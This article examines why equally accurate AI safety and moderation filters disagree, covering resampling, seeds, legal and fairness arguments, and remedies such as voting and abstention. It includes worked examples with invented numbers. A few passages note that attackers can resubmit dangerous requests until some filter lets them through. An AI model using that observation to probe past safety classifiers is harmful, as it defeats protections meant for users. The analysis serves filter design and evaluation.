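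*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a filter that retrieves similar past decisions from a library of 40,000 cases. When the library had the same number of cases for every label, the lowest recall for any label was 76.6%. It fell to 51.4% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest. Macro-F1, which gives every label equal weight, fell from 83.8% to 69.3%. The library stayed the same size, so cases with common labels replaced those with rare ones.

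In TWGuard, by contrast, the less balanced training data gave slightly better results, but the balanced version had no more unsafe examples and far fewer safe ones. Balancing the case library added more cases with rare labels. Both results are consistent with the view that the number of distinct examples matters more than the ratio. In a separate test, making half of the library near-duplicates lowered macro-F1 from 83.8% to 76.3%, so copies were a poor substitute for new cases.

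### Disagreement at a fixed ratio

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a current safety classifier several times at each of two class ratios and counted how often the resulting labels conflicted. The studies above measure accuracy and, in a few cases, which way a filter's decisions shift, but they don't report how often filters retrained at the same ratio disagree.

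If rebalancing the training data changes which messages get blocked, that doesn't show that filters trained at the same ratio disagree more. Suppose all filters trained on the original data label every message identically, and so do all filters trained on balanced data, but the two groups differ on 700 messages. The outcome then depends no more on the random seed than it did before balancing. Conversely, balanced filters could match the originals' average precision and recall but disagree with one another twice as often.

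The nearest recent result comes from chemistry. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) measures how often predictions change between models trained on different random draws of the same data. On three data sets where the rarer class made up 22% to 30% of examples, predictions for that class changed two to four times as often as predictions for the common class. Cavus found a similar gap in credit data.

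Neither study involved balancing, and harmful messages are usually much rarer than this. But if safety classifiers behave in the same way, the overall disagreement rate could be low even when filters often disagree on harmful messages. For example, if 0.5% of messages were harmful, retrained filters could disagree on 20% of the harmful messages and 1% of the harmless ones, but on only 1.1% of all messages.

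## When does disagreement make a filter's decision arbitrary?

Even if resampling makes equally accurate filters disagree more, it doesn't follow that their decisions are arbitrary. Suppose a platform blocks a joke about killing a houseplant. It trained its filter with random seed 1, and a filter trained with seed 42 would have been just as accurate but would have let the joke through. The author could call the decision arbitrary and mean any of three things:

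- Another equally good filter would have decided otherwise.
- Nobody can give a reason for the decision.
- The filter treats like cases differently.

The complaint is true in the first sense. It may be false in the third, because a filter with a fixed threshold applies the same boundary to everyone. It would block the same joke no matter who posted it. The table shows how one sense can apply without the others.

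| Decision | Would an equally good filter differ? | Is there a reason for it? | Does the filter treat like cases alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks a borderline joke, and another seed would have passed it | Yes | None for preferring this label | Yes, for identical jokes |
| Every filter blocks harmless messages that name a certain street, because copied harmful examples named it | No | No | No, since messages naming other streets pass |
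| A filter built on a chat model blocks a message on Monday and passes it on Tuesday | Possibly | No | No |
| A filter blocks crude insults under a strict published rule | Not under the same rule | Yes | Yes |

The street example matters for resampling because heavy copying could teach every filter the same accidental rule. The filters would then agree perfectly, but their decisions would still have no good basis, so low disagreement doesn't show that a filter's decisions are well founded.

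The complaint that a filter treats like cases differently is also ambiguous. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) distinguishes between applying a rule consistently and having a rule that gives the same result to everyone who is alike for its purpose. Software usually applies its rule consistently, but no imperfect filter gives the same result to all like cases. A filter that catches 400 of 500 harmful messages misses 100 that may be just as harmful. In this second sense, the complaint is that the filter could be more accurate.

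### The human rights argument

Gomez and colleagues argue that disagreement between equally accurate toxicity filters violates the principles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 parties. Their argument has three parts.

Article 19 protects freedom of expression and allows restrictions on speech only if the law provides for them and they are necessary. If a filter trained with one random seed removes a piece of journalism that the same filter trained with another seed would have left up, the removal depends on chance rather than law. Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin.

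They also argue that filters discriminate if conflicting labels are more common for statements about some groups than about others, as happened in their experiments. This standard is very strict, because some difference between groups is almost inevitable and they would count it as discrimination even if it had a clear explanation. The rate of conflict also doesn't show whether a filter removes too much speech about a group or too little.

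The last part concerns procedure. A judge who decides cases by flipping a coin follows no rule, and isn't impartial either if they do this more often in cases about certain groups. The judge also hides how the decision was made. The point about concealment seems strongest, because nobody can tell from a single filter whether equally accurate filters would disagree with its decision. Users can't compare it with other filters, so someone whose post is blocked can't raise the problem in an appeal.

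The treaty binds states rather than companies. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that platform laws and international frameworks indirectly bind companies to its principles. Their argument is more useful as a standard for lawmakers and platforms than as proof that any platform has broken the law.

### Is randomness itself the wrong?

Gomez and colleagues find conflicting labels on 34% of statements, but they say the randomness itself violates the principles, regardless of how many statements it affects. If so, a filter with conflicting labels on 0.1% of statements would also violate the principles, as would almost any neural network that starts from random values.

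A filter's decision can seem arbitrary even when chance plays no part in it. Suppose the platform adopts a written policy of always using seed 1, so that training on the same data and hardware gives the same filter every time. The author of the houseplant joke is no better off, because the number 1 has nothing to do with whether the joke is harmful. The problem seems to be that no reason connects the label to the platform's rules, and randomness is only one way for that to happen.

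Randomness can also be acceptable. Creel and Hellman point out that people often regard lotteries as a model of fairness. Many courts assign cases to judges at random, although some judges are stricter than others, and few people think this violates due process. Another important difference between the coin-flipping judge and a filter is that the judge flips a coin in each case, whereas the company draws its seed once and applies the resulting boundary to everybody.

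The amount of disagreement matters even within the argument of Gomez and colleagues. They concede that if conflicts were negligible, ignoring them might be acceptable. Their discrimination argument depends entirely on comparing how much filters disagree about each group, and the requirement that restrictions on speech be proportionate also makes the amount relevant. It would be more defensible to claim that an unexplained decision is a wrong that becomes more serious as more people are affected and as they lose more.

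Ordinary people don't seem to share the focus on procedure. The survey in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) found that respondents thought multiplicity reduced the fairness of outcomes but not of procedures, the opposite of what earlier work suggested. They also strongly opposed the two simplest ways to handle multiplicity, which are to use one good model and ignore the others, or to choose between the possible outcomes at random. These opinions can't settle a legal question.

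### Exclusion from many services at once

Creel and Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision does not usually wrong anyone. They discuss employers and lenders, who have no fixed criteria to follow. After ruling out several meanings of "arbitrary", they conclude that the term is best understood here as a complaint that a lender's tool, on the evidence, serves the lender's own goals badly. But a lender has no duty to applicants to pursue its own profits efficiently. One mistake also doesn't show that the tool is arbitrary in this sense, because every tool makes mistakes.

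Creel and Hellman allow exceptions that matter for moderation. An applicant may have a claim if an employer announced its criteria and the applicant relied on them, although they are unsure that reliance is usually enough. The wrong would then be a broken promise rather than arbitrariness. Most large platforms publish their rules, so their users may have such a claim. Its strength depends on the wording, since a platform that writes "we remove threats" promises more than one that writes "we remove content that our systems consider risky".

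Another exception covers cases where other rights are at stake, as in criminal justice. If freedom of expression is also such a right, the two papers may conflict less than they seem to. Someone could accept Creel and Hellman's view of loans and still think a platform owes its users reasons for removing their posts.

For Creel and Hellman, the main wrong is systemic exclusion. A person rejected by one lender can try another, but if every lender uses the same tool, they will all reject that person. The harm depends on how many decision-makers exclude the person and how important the opportunity is. Having one joke removed is trivial, but losing a business account on every major platform could take away someone's livelihood. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, and there is none when the tool's decisions are arbitrary.

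Being rejected everywhere isn't always unjust. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) gives the example of people who try to become lawyers without passing the bar exam. Similarly, every service should reject a request for help making a nerve agent. Systemic exclusion is a concern when the rejected messages are acceptable.

Suppose 14% of equally good filters would block an acceptable post, which matches the average split on contested statements in the toxicity experiments. If five services share one randomly chosen filter, the chance that all five block the post is 14%. If each service independently chooses its own filter, the chance that all five block it is only about 0.005%, but the chance that at least one does is 53%. The expected number of services that block the post is 0.7 either way, but independent choices spread out the mistaken blocks so that the author can usually post somewhere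 else.

Real filters are less independent than this, and using several does not help someone whom all of them misjudge. Creel and Hellman note that image classifiers from different teams developed similar flaws because they learned from the same database, ImageNet. In the toxicity experiments, a filter retrained with a new seed repeated more than three quarters of the original's mistakes. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, add that structural biases can lead all equally good models to treat some qualified people as risky.

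Creel and Hellman recommend preventing any one company's algorithm from dominating a sector, and keeping several good models and choosing one at random for each decision. Random selection works less well for a safety filter, because a user could resubmit a dangerous request until it reached a model that allowed it.

The case against a single shared algorithm is disputed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies to Creel and Hellman, among others, and warns against a quick analogy with agriculture, where a single crop is vulnerable to a single disease. It also considers the objection that a single algorithm is too easy to game. That objection has some merit for safety filters, because any wording that gets past a shared filter gets past it on every service that uses it.

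Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that decisions can get worse overall when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each of them individually. This result may not apply to moderation, because the paper studies the screening of job and loan applicants, and platforms don't compete to select the best posts from a shared pool.

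### When is consistency better than diversity?

Gur-Arieh and Lee's answer in *Consistently Arbitrary or Arbitrarily Consistent* (2025), as Ganesh and colleagues summarise it, is that diversity is preferable when a question is normative or many actors make the decision, because it prevents blanket rejections. Consistency is preferable when a question is factual or only one actor decides, because it maintains trust. A developer may then have to be "arbitrarily consistent", which means choosing one model without a special reason and sticking to it.

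In moderation, these criteria can point in opposite directions:

| | Factual question: does this prompt ask for working malware? | Normative question: is this joke demeaning? |
|---|---|---|
| One service | Consistency | The criteria conflict |
| Many services | The criteria conflict | Diversity |

For a normative question on one service, consistency seems better. Users can compare the service's decisions, and they will reasonably object if it removes one joke and leaves an identical one up. People who dislike its standards can still go elsewhere if other services have different ones.

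Consistency also seems better for factual questions across many services, if the shared filter is good. Suppose 80% of equally good filters would block a certain request for malware. If five services share one randomly chosen filter, the request has a 20% chance of getting through. If each service chooses independently, an attacker who tries all five has a 67% chance of getting the request through at least one. Independent filters give the attacker more chances, just as they do for the author of an acceptable post.

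A single filter for everything is therefore hard to defend. Services could share a filter for malware and weapons but set their own standards for insults and jokes. This would limit systemic exclusion where reasonable people have different values, without giving attackers many chances to find a weak filter.

### Messages that divide people

The retrained toxicity filters disagreed both on statements that had divided human annotators and on statements the annotators had labeled unanimously. These two kinds of disagreement warrant different objections.

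If informed people disagree about a message, a platform can often give a reason for either label. It might remove a joke because some readers find it demeaning, or leave it up because the target is a public figure. The decision is arbitrary if the random seed used in training determines which label the joke gets. The platform can fix this by choosing a rule and applying it, even if some users still think the rule is wrong.

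If people all agree that a message is acceptable, there is no good reason to block it. A filter that blocks it has made a mistake, and the message's author can complain without mentioning other filters. Disagreement between filters still matters, because it shows that an equally accurate filter could have avoided the mistake. It can also help a platform find such mistakes before users do.

Gomez and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with arbitrary outcomes rather than errors. The two are hard to separate in clear cases, where at least one filter is wrong whenever two disagree. The distinction makes more sense for messages without an agreed label.

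### Is a class ratio a policy choice?

Unlike a random seed, a class ratio can reflect what a platform is trying to achieve, because it builds in a judgement about how bad misses are compared with false alarms. A company might defend treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm for requests about weapons, but not for rude jokes.

If two companies choose different ratios for good reasons, a conflict between their filters on a borderline message reflects different policies. Gomez and colleagues similarly write that conflicts due to clear and explainable differences in decision-making would not violate procedure or freedom of expression, but they make no such exception for discrimination. A ratio chosen for good reasons could still have unjustified effects on a particular group, for example if the examples added to the training data made a filter flag messages in one language more often.

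Developers may choose a ratio without any such reasoning. *Systemizing Multiplicity* distinguishes intentional choices from conventional and arbitrary ones. Balancing the classes equally because other developers do so is a conventional choice. It isn't random, but it doesn't explain why a filter should block a particular message.

Conventional choices can also make filters too similar. *Systemizing Multiplicity* notes that different algorithms can produce uniform outcomes even if they share only some components. If every developer resamples its training data to 50% harmful content, their filters may all become stricter with the same borderline messages. When uniform outcomes are the greater concern and no intentional choice is possible, the paper recommends arbitrary choices over conventional ones. A company can usually choose a class ratio intentionally, because it can estimate how harmful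 misses and false alarms are.

Even if a developer can justify its resampling ratio, and so keeps 1,000 of 99,000 harmless messages, it has no reason to prefer one random selection of 1,000 over another. It can defend how strict its filter is, but not every label that results from the selection.

A class ratio is also an indirect way to set policy, since its effect on the scores can fade as a neural network trains. A threshold is easier to explain and adjust, and a company can still use one to set its policy if it trains its filter on balanced data to help it learn.

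Another way to supply a reason is to adopt a rule for cases where good models conflict. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* proposes giving each person the lowest risk that any of the similarly accurate models assigns. It uses data on about 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where staff have used a risk assessment tool since 2009. It also finds that having many similarly accurate models doesn't necessarily lead to severe disagreement.

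The equivalent rule for speech would be to block a post only if every filter flags it. For weapons or malware, a company might instead block anything that at least one filter flags. The first rule misses more harmful content and the second raises more false alarms, but under either one the company can give the user a reason that doesn't depend on which filter it happened to train.

### Decisions that flip after an update

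Most users never learn that another filter would have treated them differently unless the platform replaces its filter and they see a decision change. *Exploring Predictive Arbitrariness as Unfairness via Predictive Multiplicity and Predictive Churn* connects disagreement between equally good models with predictive churn, the expected number of predictions that flip between two consecutively trained models.

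Suppose the platform retrains its filter every month, and each version is an independent draw from the equally good filters, 14% of which would block the acceptable post. An author who submits the post once under each of twelve versions has an 84% chance of seeing it both blocked and allowed. In that case the platform has treated identical posts differently, even if each version applies its own boundary consistently.

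A flip isn't arbitrary when the update corrects a mistake or puts a new policy into effect. But if the old and new filters each make 700 errors and disagree on 700 messages, the update corrects 350 errors and introduces 350 new ones. The people affected by the new errors don't benefit from the corrections, and the platform can't justify those errors by better overall accuracy.

Watson-Daniels (2024), in *The Roads Not Taken*, found that predictions unstable under updates overlapped by more than 50% with ambiguous ones, on which equally good models conflict. A developer could therefore use disagreement between current models to anticipate many of the flips an update will cause, but would miss many others. The finding is more impressive if ambiguous cases are rare. An overlap of 50% would be ten times what chance would produce if 5% of the data were ambiguous, but only slightly more than chance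 if 40% were.

Resampling can flip a filter's decisions between versions in two ways. Drawing a new random sample for each version trains the filters on different examples, which probably causes more flips. Changing the class ratio tends to flip borderline decisions in one direction. This in effect changes the platform's policy, and users who rely on its published rules have a good case for being told. Reusing the same sample and ratio would reduce both kinds of flip, but the filter's labels would still depend on an arbitrary sample.

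### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other intermediaries to publish transparency reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated moderation tools. Article 42 requires very large platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language.

Neither article requires companies to report how often equally accurate filters disagree. Filters P and Q from the earlier example could have identical entries in a transparency report despite their disagreements. Article 15 also doesn't prescribe a formula for the error rate. A company using filter P could truthfully report an error rate of 0.7%, although 60% of the messages the filter flags are acceptable.

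Other parts of the Act deal more directly with unexplained decisions. Article 17 requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove content, including whether they used automated means. Article 20 lets users complain and bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. These rules help less with borderline messages than with clear mistakes, because the statement may cite a real rule without showing that an equally accurate filter would have applied it differently.

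Frohnapfel and colleagues propose using the EU's AI Act to reveal such disagreement. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, and Articles 11 and 13 require their providers to document performance. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that this includes performance for specific individuals. They suggest that providers give organisations using a system a tool to calculate each person's conflict ratio, which measures how evenly good models split. When the ratio is high, they say, a human should take part in the decision.

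The Act may not require this. It refers to accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider might comply by reporting results for groups, and Article 13 requires such information only "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues present conflict ratios as one possible way to comply and acknowledge that parts of their proposal go beyond current duties.

The proposal also wouldn't cover most moderation filters, because the high-risk categories include medical devices, education, employment and access to essential services, but not ordinary content moderation. When the paper appeared, most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, and the European Commission had proposed amendments. A platform could still adopt conflict ratios voluntarily and send the most contested messages to human moderators.

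Human review removes the arbitrariness only if the reviewers don't simply follow the filter. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an experiment in selective college admissions that randomly assigned each reviewer to see scores from one of two equally accurate models. A platform could run the same test with two filters. If its moderators' final decisions depended on which filter's score they saw, the choice of filter would still determine the outcome in some cases.

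## How can a team measure and reduce disagreement caused by resampling?

A team can train the same filter many times with each resampling method, set all the copies to flag the same number of messages, and count how often they disagree. Changing the threshold removes disagreement that comes from heavier flagging. If the copies still disagree after this adjustment, they rank messages differently, and the team needs a remedy that takes more computing or labor, such as combining several filters or having people review contested messages.

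### A test procedure

The test compares six ways of preparing the training data:

| Training data | What varies between runs | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | Seed | The baseline |
| Natural proportions with class weights | Seed | Stronger emphasis on harmful messages, with the same data |
| Random oversampling | Seed and copies | The effect of duplicates |
| Undersampling, one fixed sample | Seed | The loss of harmless examples |
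| Undersampling, a fresh sample each time | Seed and sample | The choice of harmless examples |
| Example filtering | Seed | The loss of duplicate or doubtful examples |

The procedure then has five steps:

1. Train about 20 filters on each version of the data, using the same 20 seeds each time. Tune each version separately but with equal effort, because settings that suit 100,000 examples may not suit 2,000.
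2. Collect recent traffic at its natural prevalence, say 100,000 messages that no filter saw in training. Give each filter its own threshold so that it flags the same number of them, such as 600.
3. Ask several annotators to label every message that at least one filter flags. Treat messages that divide them as borderline.
4. Discard filters that catch far fewer harmful messages than the others. Harmful messages that every filter misses don't affect this comparison, so the team doesn't have to find them.
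5. Calculate pairwise disagreement among the filters trained on each version of the data, separately for harmful, harmless and borderline messages.

The labelling in step 3 is manageable because messages that every filter passes can't produce a disagreement. The team does need to label a random sample of those messages to estimate either recall or the share of all harmful messages on which filters disagree.

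The team should filter examples only in the training data. It should also record how many harmful and harmless examples it removed, because removing mostly harmless ones changes the class ratio too.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the 100,000 test messages include 400 harmful, 1,000 borderline and 98,600 harmless ones. The team compares filters trained on natural proportions with filters trained on oversampled data. All the numbers in this table are invented.

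| | Original filters, threshold 0.5 | Balanced filters, threshold 0.5 | Balanced filters, equal flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per filter | 600 | 2,400 | 600 |
| Disagreements on harmful messages | 60 (15%) | 20 (5%) | 64 (16%) |
| Disagreements on borderline messages | 150 (15%) | 300 (30%) | 180 (18%) |
| Disagreements on harmless messages | 90 (0.09%) | 580 (0.59%) | 86 (0.09%) |
| All disagreements | 300 (0.30%) | 900 (0.90%) | 330 (0.33%) |

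At a threshold of 0.5, balancing triples the disagreement between the filters, from 300 messages to 900. When the balanced filters flag only 600 messages each, they disagree on 330, 10% more than the original filters. Heavier flagging therefore accounts for 570 of the 600 extra disagreements.

Recall hardly differs in the equal comparison. Each original filter catches 320 of the 400 harmful messages, and each balanced filter catches 318.

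The separate rows show changes that can't be seen in the total. At a threshold of 0.5, balancing reduces disagreement about harmful messages because the balanced filters catch nearly all of them. At equal flag rates, most of the small remaining increase in disagreement comes from borderline messages.

### Confidence intervals

The difference of 30 disagreements could come from chance, because another 20 seeds or another 100,000 messages would give a different number. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, introduced a method that accounts for both sources of error, which they call the Multi-Bootstrap. They developed it for comparing training procedures with 25 copies of the language model BERT. Adapted to this test, it works as follows:

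1. Draw 20 seeds at random from the 20 available, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for the original and the balanced filters.
2. Draw 100,000 test messages in the same way.
3. Calculate the difference in pairwise disagreement for this draw.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the range ran from −10 to 70, the team couldn't rule out that balancing had no effect at equal flag rates.

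Using the same seeds for both groups narrows the interval if sharing a seed makes two filters more alike. For groups with nothing in common, Sellam and colleagues recommend drawing seeds separately for each group, which usually gives a wider, more cautious interval.

Their proof covers measures that average over single models, such as accuracy, so applying the method to pairs of filters goes beyond what they proved. When a seed appears twice in a draw, the team should skip the resulting pair, because comparing a filter with itself would always show no disagreement. With 20 seeds, including these pairs would lower the estimate by about 5%.

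### Separating the seed from the sample

Filters trained on fresh undersamples differ in both their seeds and their harmless examples. To separate their effects, the team can draw five samples and train five filters on each, all with different seeds. These 25 filters form 50 pairs that share a sample and 250 pairs that don't.

For a single message, the disagreement rate between two independently trained filters is twice the variance of the label, if 1 means "flag" and 0 means "pass". The law of total variance splits that variance into a part that arises within a sample and a part that arises between samples:

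$$\underbrace{d_{\text{different}}}_{\text{different samples}}=\underbrace{d_{\text{same}}}_{\text{seed}}+\underbrace{\left(d_{\text{different}}-d_{\text{same}}\right)}_{\text{sample}}$$

Here $d_{\text{same}}$ is the average disagreement between filters that share a sample, and $d_{\text{different}}$ is the average between filters that don't. Suppose these are 330 and 450 disagreements per 100,000 messages. The seed then accounts for 330 of the 450 disagreements, and the sample for the other 120.

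A team that trained all its filters on one fixed sample would see only the 330.

A simpler design keeps the seed constant and varies only the data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) did this for language models trained on three random selections of web text with one training seed. For a model with 1.34 billion parameters, the average benchmark score had a standard deviation of 0.26 percentage points across selections and 0.41 across training seeds. For a model with 3.33 billion parameters, the figures were 0.45 and 0.09. With only three runs per figure, a gap of at least fivefold in either direction would occur about 8% of the time even if the data selection and the seed had equal effects.

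Using the same seed also doesn't remove the randomness of training. The seed sets the order of the examples, but training will still go differently if the examples are different.

A seed controls several random choices. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the starting weights and the order of the training data contributed about equally to differences in performance. The balance can vary by task. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) separated the effect of example order from other sources of randomness when language models learned from examples in a prompt. For Mistral-7B, order contributed a standard deviation of 5.6 points of F1 on one task, compared with 4.1 from the other sources. On another task, order contributed 3.0 and the other sources 11.5. A team should therefore measure how much each source contributes on its own data.

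### How many filters are enough?

Frohnapfel and colleagues' study of the EU's AI Act provides the most direct evidence. On a simplified version of the COMPAS court data, 500 retrained decision trees had an ambiguity of 48%, compared with 52% for the complete set of more than two million qualifying trees. In tests with US employment data, the estimates stabilized well before 253 models, provided that the researchers varied both the training data and the settings.

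These results may not apply to rare harmful content, because Frohnapfel and colleagues first balanced any data set in which one class made up more than 60% of the examples.

About ten fine-tuned language models may be enough for some purposes. Banerjee and colleagues drew groups of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 30 models from a pool of 100 and used each group to decide which predictions needed human review. Most of the improvement came between three and ten models, and larger groups gave results close to those of the full pool.

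The number of filters needed also depends on what the team wants to measure. Twenty filters form 190 pairs, which can give a useful estimate of average disagreement over many messages. Judging individual messages takes more filters. If 14% of all equally good filters would classify a message differently from the rest, ten filters would still all agree about 22% of the time, and twenty would about 5% of the time.

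### Changing the threshold instead of the data

If the extra disagreement disappears when the filters flag content at equal rates, the simplest remedy is to train on the natural proportions and tune the threshold. Intharah and colleagues point out that tuning the threshold shifts a model's decisions as resampling does, but without changing its probabilities. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which retested published models of clinical risk, concludes that a tuned threshold can provide many of the benefits credited to resampling.

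Some evidence suggests that neural networks need more than this. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) compared the two approaches on 45 tabular tasks. The table shows the average gain in F1 over a model with no resampling and a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Tuned threshold only | SMOTE and tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 |
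| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Small neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 |

SMOTE added nothing for three of the four models but helped the neural network a great deal. Text filters are usually neural networks, so a team shouldn't assume that a threshold can replace resampling. But 30 of the 45 tasks used artificial data, and the network was far smaller than a language model.

Tuning a threshold is also unreliable when harm is very rare. The average gain in F1 peaked at 0.120 when there were 15 to 40 common examples for every rare one, and fell to 0.045 when there were more than 100. Musayev suggests that at that higher ratio the validation data contain too few rare examples to locate the best threshold.

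Choosing a threshold from labeled examples can also create disagreement. On credit card data with 492 frauds among 284,807 payments, the best threshold for a random forest averaged 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.126 across five splits of the data. Each split had only about 79 frauds to use in choosing the threshold. Setting the threshold by flag rate avoids this problem because it uses all the traffic and needs no labels.

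A team that still wants to resample can limit the side effects by resampling less. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, calibration got steadily worse as the share of synthetic examples grew. Undersampling did more damage than SMOTE, especially on highly imbalanced data. The standard odds correction repaired the undersampled models but not the SMOTE models.

Adjusting thresholds cannot remove disagreement that remains at equal flag rates. Making the filters more accurate can reduce it, since filters disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Lockfisch and colleagues trained 50 copies each of a small and a large version of an image classifier. On two of five medical tasks, the larger version raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, and the share of images on which all copies agreed rose by about 10 and 13 points. On the other three, accuracy and overall agreement barely changed.

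### Majority vote

A company can train several filters and use the majority label. Suppose 14% of equally good filters would block an acceptable post. A majority of five independently trained filters would block it only 2.2% of the time. Two companies that each used such a vote would disagree about the post 4.3% of the time, compared with 24% if each used one filter.

Voting helps much less when the filters are almost evenly split. If 45% of them would block the post, a majority vote among five would still block it 41% of the time.

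Combining filters suits undersampling because each filter can learn from a different sample. *A replica analysis of under-bagging* (2024) describes this approach as a way to reduce the variance that comes from discarding data. If each filter trains on 1,000 of 99,000 harmless messages, one filter uses about 1% of them, and twenty filters together use about 18%. However, the company has to run every filter on every message.

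A vote among filters can't correct a bias they all share. If heavy copying of training examples has led every filter to flag a street name, they will all vote for the same wrong answer. Retrained toxicity filters repeated more than three quarters of one another's mistakes, so a vote would probably leave most of those errors in place.

Under a majority vote, a post that three of five filters block gets the same label as one that all five block, so the company should record how many filters blocked each post as well as the label.

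### Abstaining when filters disagree

A system can pass a message to a person when the filters' vote is close, instead of always following the majority. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) uses a statistical test to decide what counts as close. The system returns the majority label only if filters voting by fair coin toss would produce a split that lopsided at most 5% of the time.

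Five filters can never pass this test, because even a unanimous vote has a 6.25% probability. With ten filters, at least nine must agree, and with twenty, at least fifteen.

The procedure guarantees that, for any input, the chance of returning a label other than the one most models would choose is at most 5%. In practice, the researchers built 24 of these systems for each tabular data set and ten for each set of images, and no two systems gave the same input opposite labels. The table shows how often single models disagreed and how often the combined systems abstained.

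| Data set | Inputs on which some single models disagreed | Abstentions with 10 models | Abstentions with 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Warfarin dosing | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| US income | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Clothing images | 6.1% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Seizures | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Tissue images | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

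Black and colleagues don't count it as a conflict when one system returns a label and another abstains. Systems that never return opposite labels can therefore still treat the same input differently. One might immediately block what a user submits, while another sends it to a person for review.

Lockfisch and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which a group of models abstains unless all of them agree. Larger groups therefore abstain more often. If 5% of models dissent on an image, a pair of models abstains 9.5% of the time, five models 23% and ten models 40%. The stricter rule improved consistency on most tasks. On breast ultrasounds, however, consistency fell with two of the four types of model, and with one of those two it fell only for groups of five or ten. On chest X-rays, the groups still made some errors unanimously, so those cases never reached a doctor.

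Abstention gives reviewers more work. In the invented example, any two balanced filters that flag 600 messages each disagree on 330 of every 100,000 messages, so a company that used two filters and reviewed every conflict would review more than half as many messages as each filter flags. Reviewers may also disagree with one another, particularly about borderline messages.

A team also has to decide what happens to a message while it waits for review. A social media company can leave a post up or hide it until somebody has looked at it, but a chatbot has to respond within seconds, so its default action is often final.

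### Choosing messages for review with fewer filters

Counting votes discards useful information, because a filter that scores a message at 0.51 gives the same vote as one that scores it at 0.99. Banerjee and colleagues use the scores themselves in a measure that works even with a single model:

$$c(x)=\left|\bar f(x)-\tfrac12\right|-\frac{1}{SM}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\left|f_k(x)-f_k(v_j)\right|$$

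The first term is the margin, the distance between the average score $\bar f(x)$ of $M$ models and the threshold of one half. The second is local variability, which is how much each model's score changes on average across $S$ slightly altered versions $v_j$ of the input's embedding.

Suppose a message has an average score of 0.90 and its scores change by 0.05 when the embedding changes slightly. Its consistency score is 0.40 − 0.05, or 0.35. Another message has an average score of 0.60 and a change of 0.15, so its consistency score is −0.05. With a cutoff of 0.25, the system would label the first message itself and send the second to a person. (One formula in the paper has this comparison the wrong way round, but the published algorithm sends low scores to review.)

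In a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, review missed about 40% of a single model's errors. The share fell to about 25% with three models and 15% with all 100. Scores from five or ten models also matched the actual disagreement in the pool more closely than scores from one model did. A team can therefore use the method with one filter, but it is noticeably weaker.

Banerjee and colleagues' method would need some changes to work for a filter of rare harm. They set the cutoff so that the share of inputs sent to people could exceed the error rate by up to 15 percentage points. For a filter with 700 errors in 100,000 messages, that would allow up to 15,700 reviews. The company would need a much lower limit on reviews and would probably let more errors through.

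The margin should also be measured from the threshold the company applies, which can be far from one half after resampling. In the fraud data Musayev tested, the best threshold for gradient boosting after SMOTE averaged 0.984. A flagged payment could then be at most 0.016 above the threshold, so even the clearest fraud would seem borderline. Measuring the margin in log-odds, which have no upper limit, would avoid this.

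Each review decision also takes a lot of computation. The researchers ran every model on 200 altered versions of each input. A company could avoid most of this computation by checking only messages whose ordinary scores fall near the threshold.

### A third label

A filter can also have a label for borderline messages, as Qwen3Guard does. The company can then see which messages are contestable without running several filters at the time of use.

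The third label replaces one boundary with two. Suppose two filters treat scores from 0.4 to 0.6 as borderline, and their scores for any message differ by at most 0.1. One filter will never label a message safe when the other labels it harmful, but one may score a message at 0.38 and label it safe while the other scores it at 0.42 and labels it borderline. If the company blocks borderline messages automatically, the choice of filter still determines whether that message gets through. The label helps only if the company treats borderline messages differently, for example by giving the user a warning or asking for more context.

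### Making the models agree

The remedies so far leave the individual filters unchanged. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin propose three methods that edit the training labels or the models' predictions.

**Outlier correction** finds examples whose labels strongly contradict the average prediction of the good models. It flips those labels in the training data and retrains the models. In the validation data, it replaces the labels with the average prediction. This makes sense for annotation errors, but a new kind of threat that every filter misses would also look like an outlier, and the method would relabel it as harmless. When harm is rare, a person should check each change.

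**Local patching** corrects a model's score for an input when the model tends to err in the same direction on similar inputs. Suppose a filter scores a new message 0.3 and gives the same score to its five nearest neighbours in the validation data. Four of the neighbours are harmful, so their scores are 0.7 too low. If four out of five is enough to count as a pattern, the method adds 0.7 to the new message's score, raising it to 1. It keeps the change only if this doesn't increase the average squared error on the neighbours.

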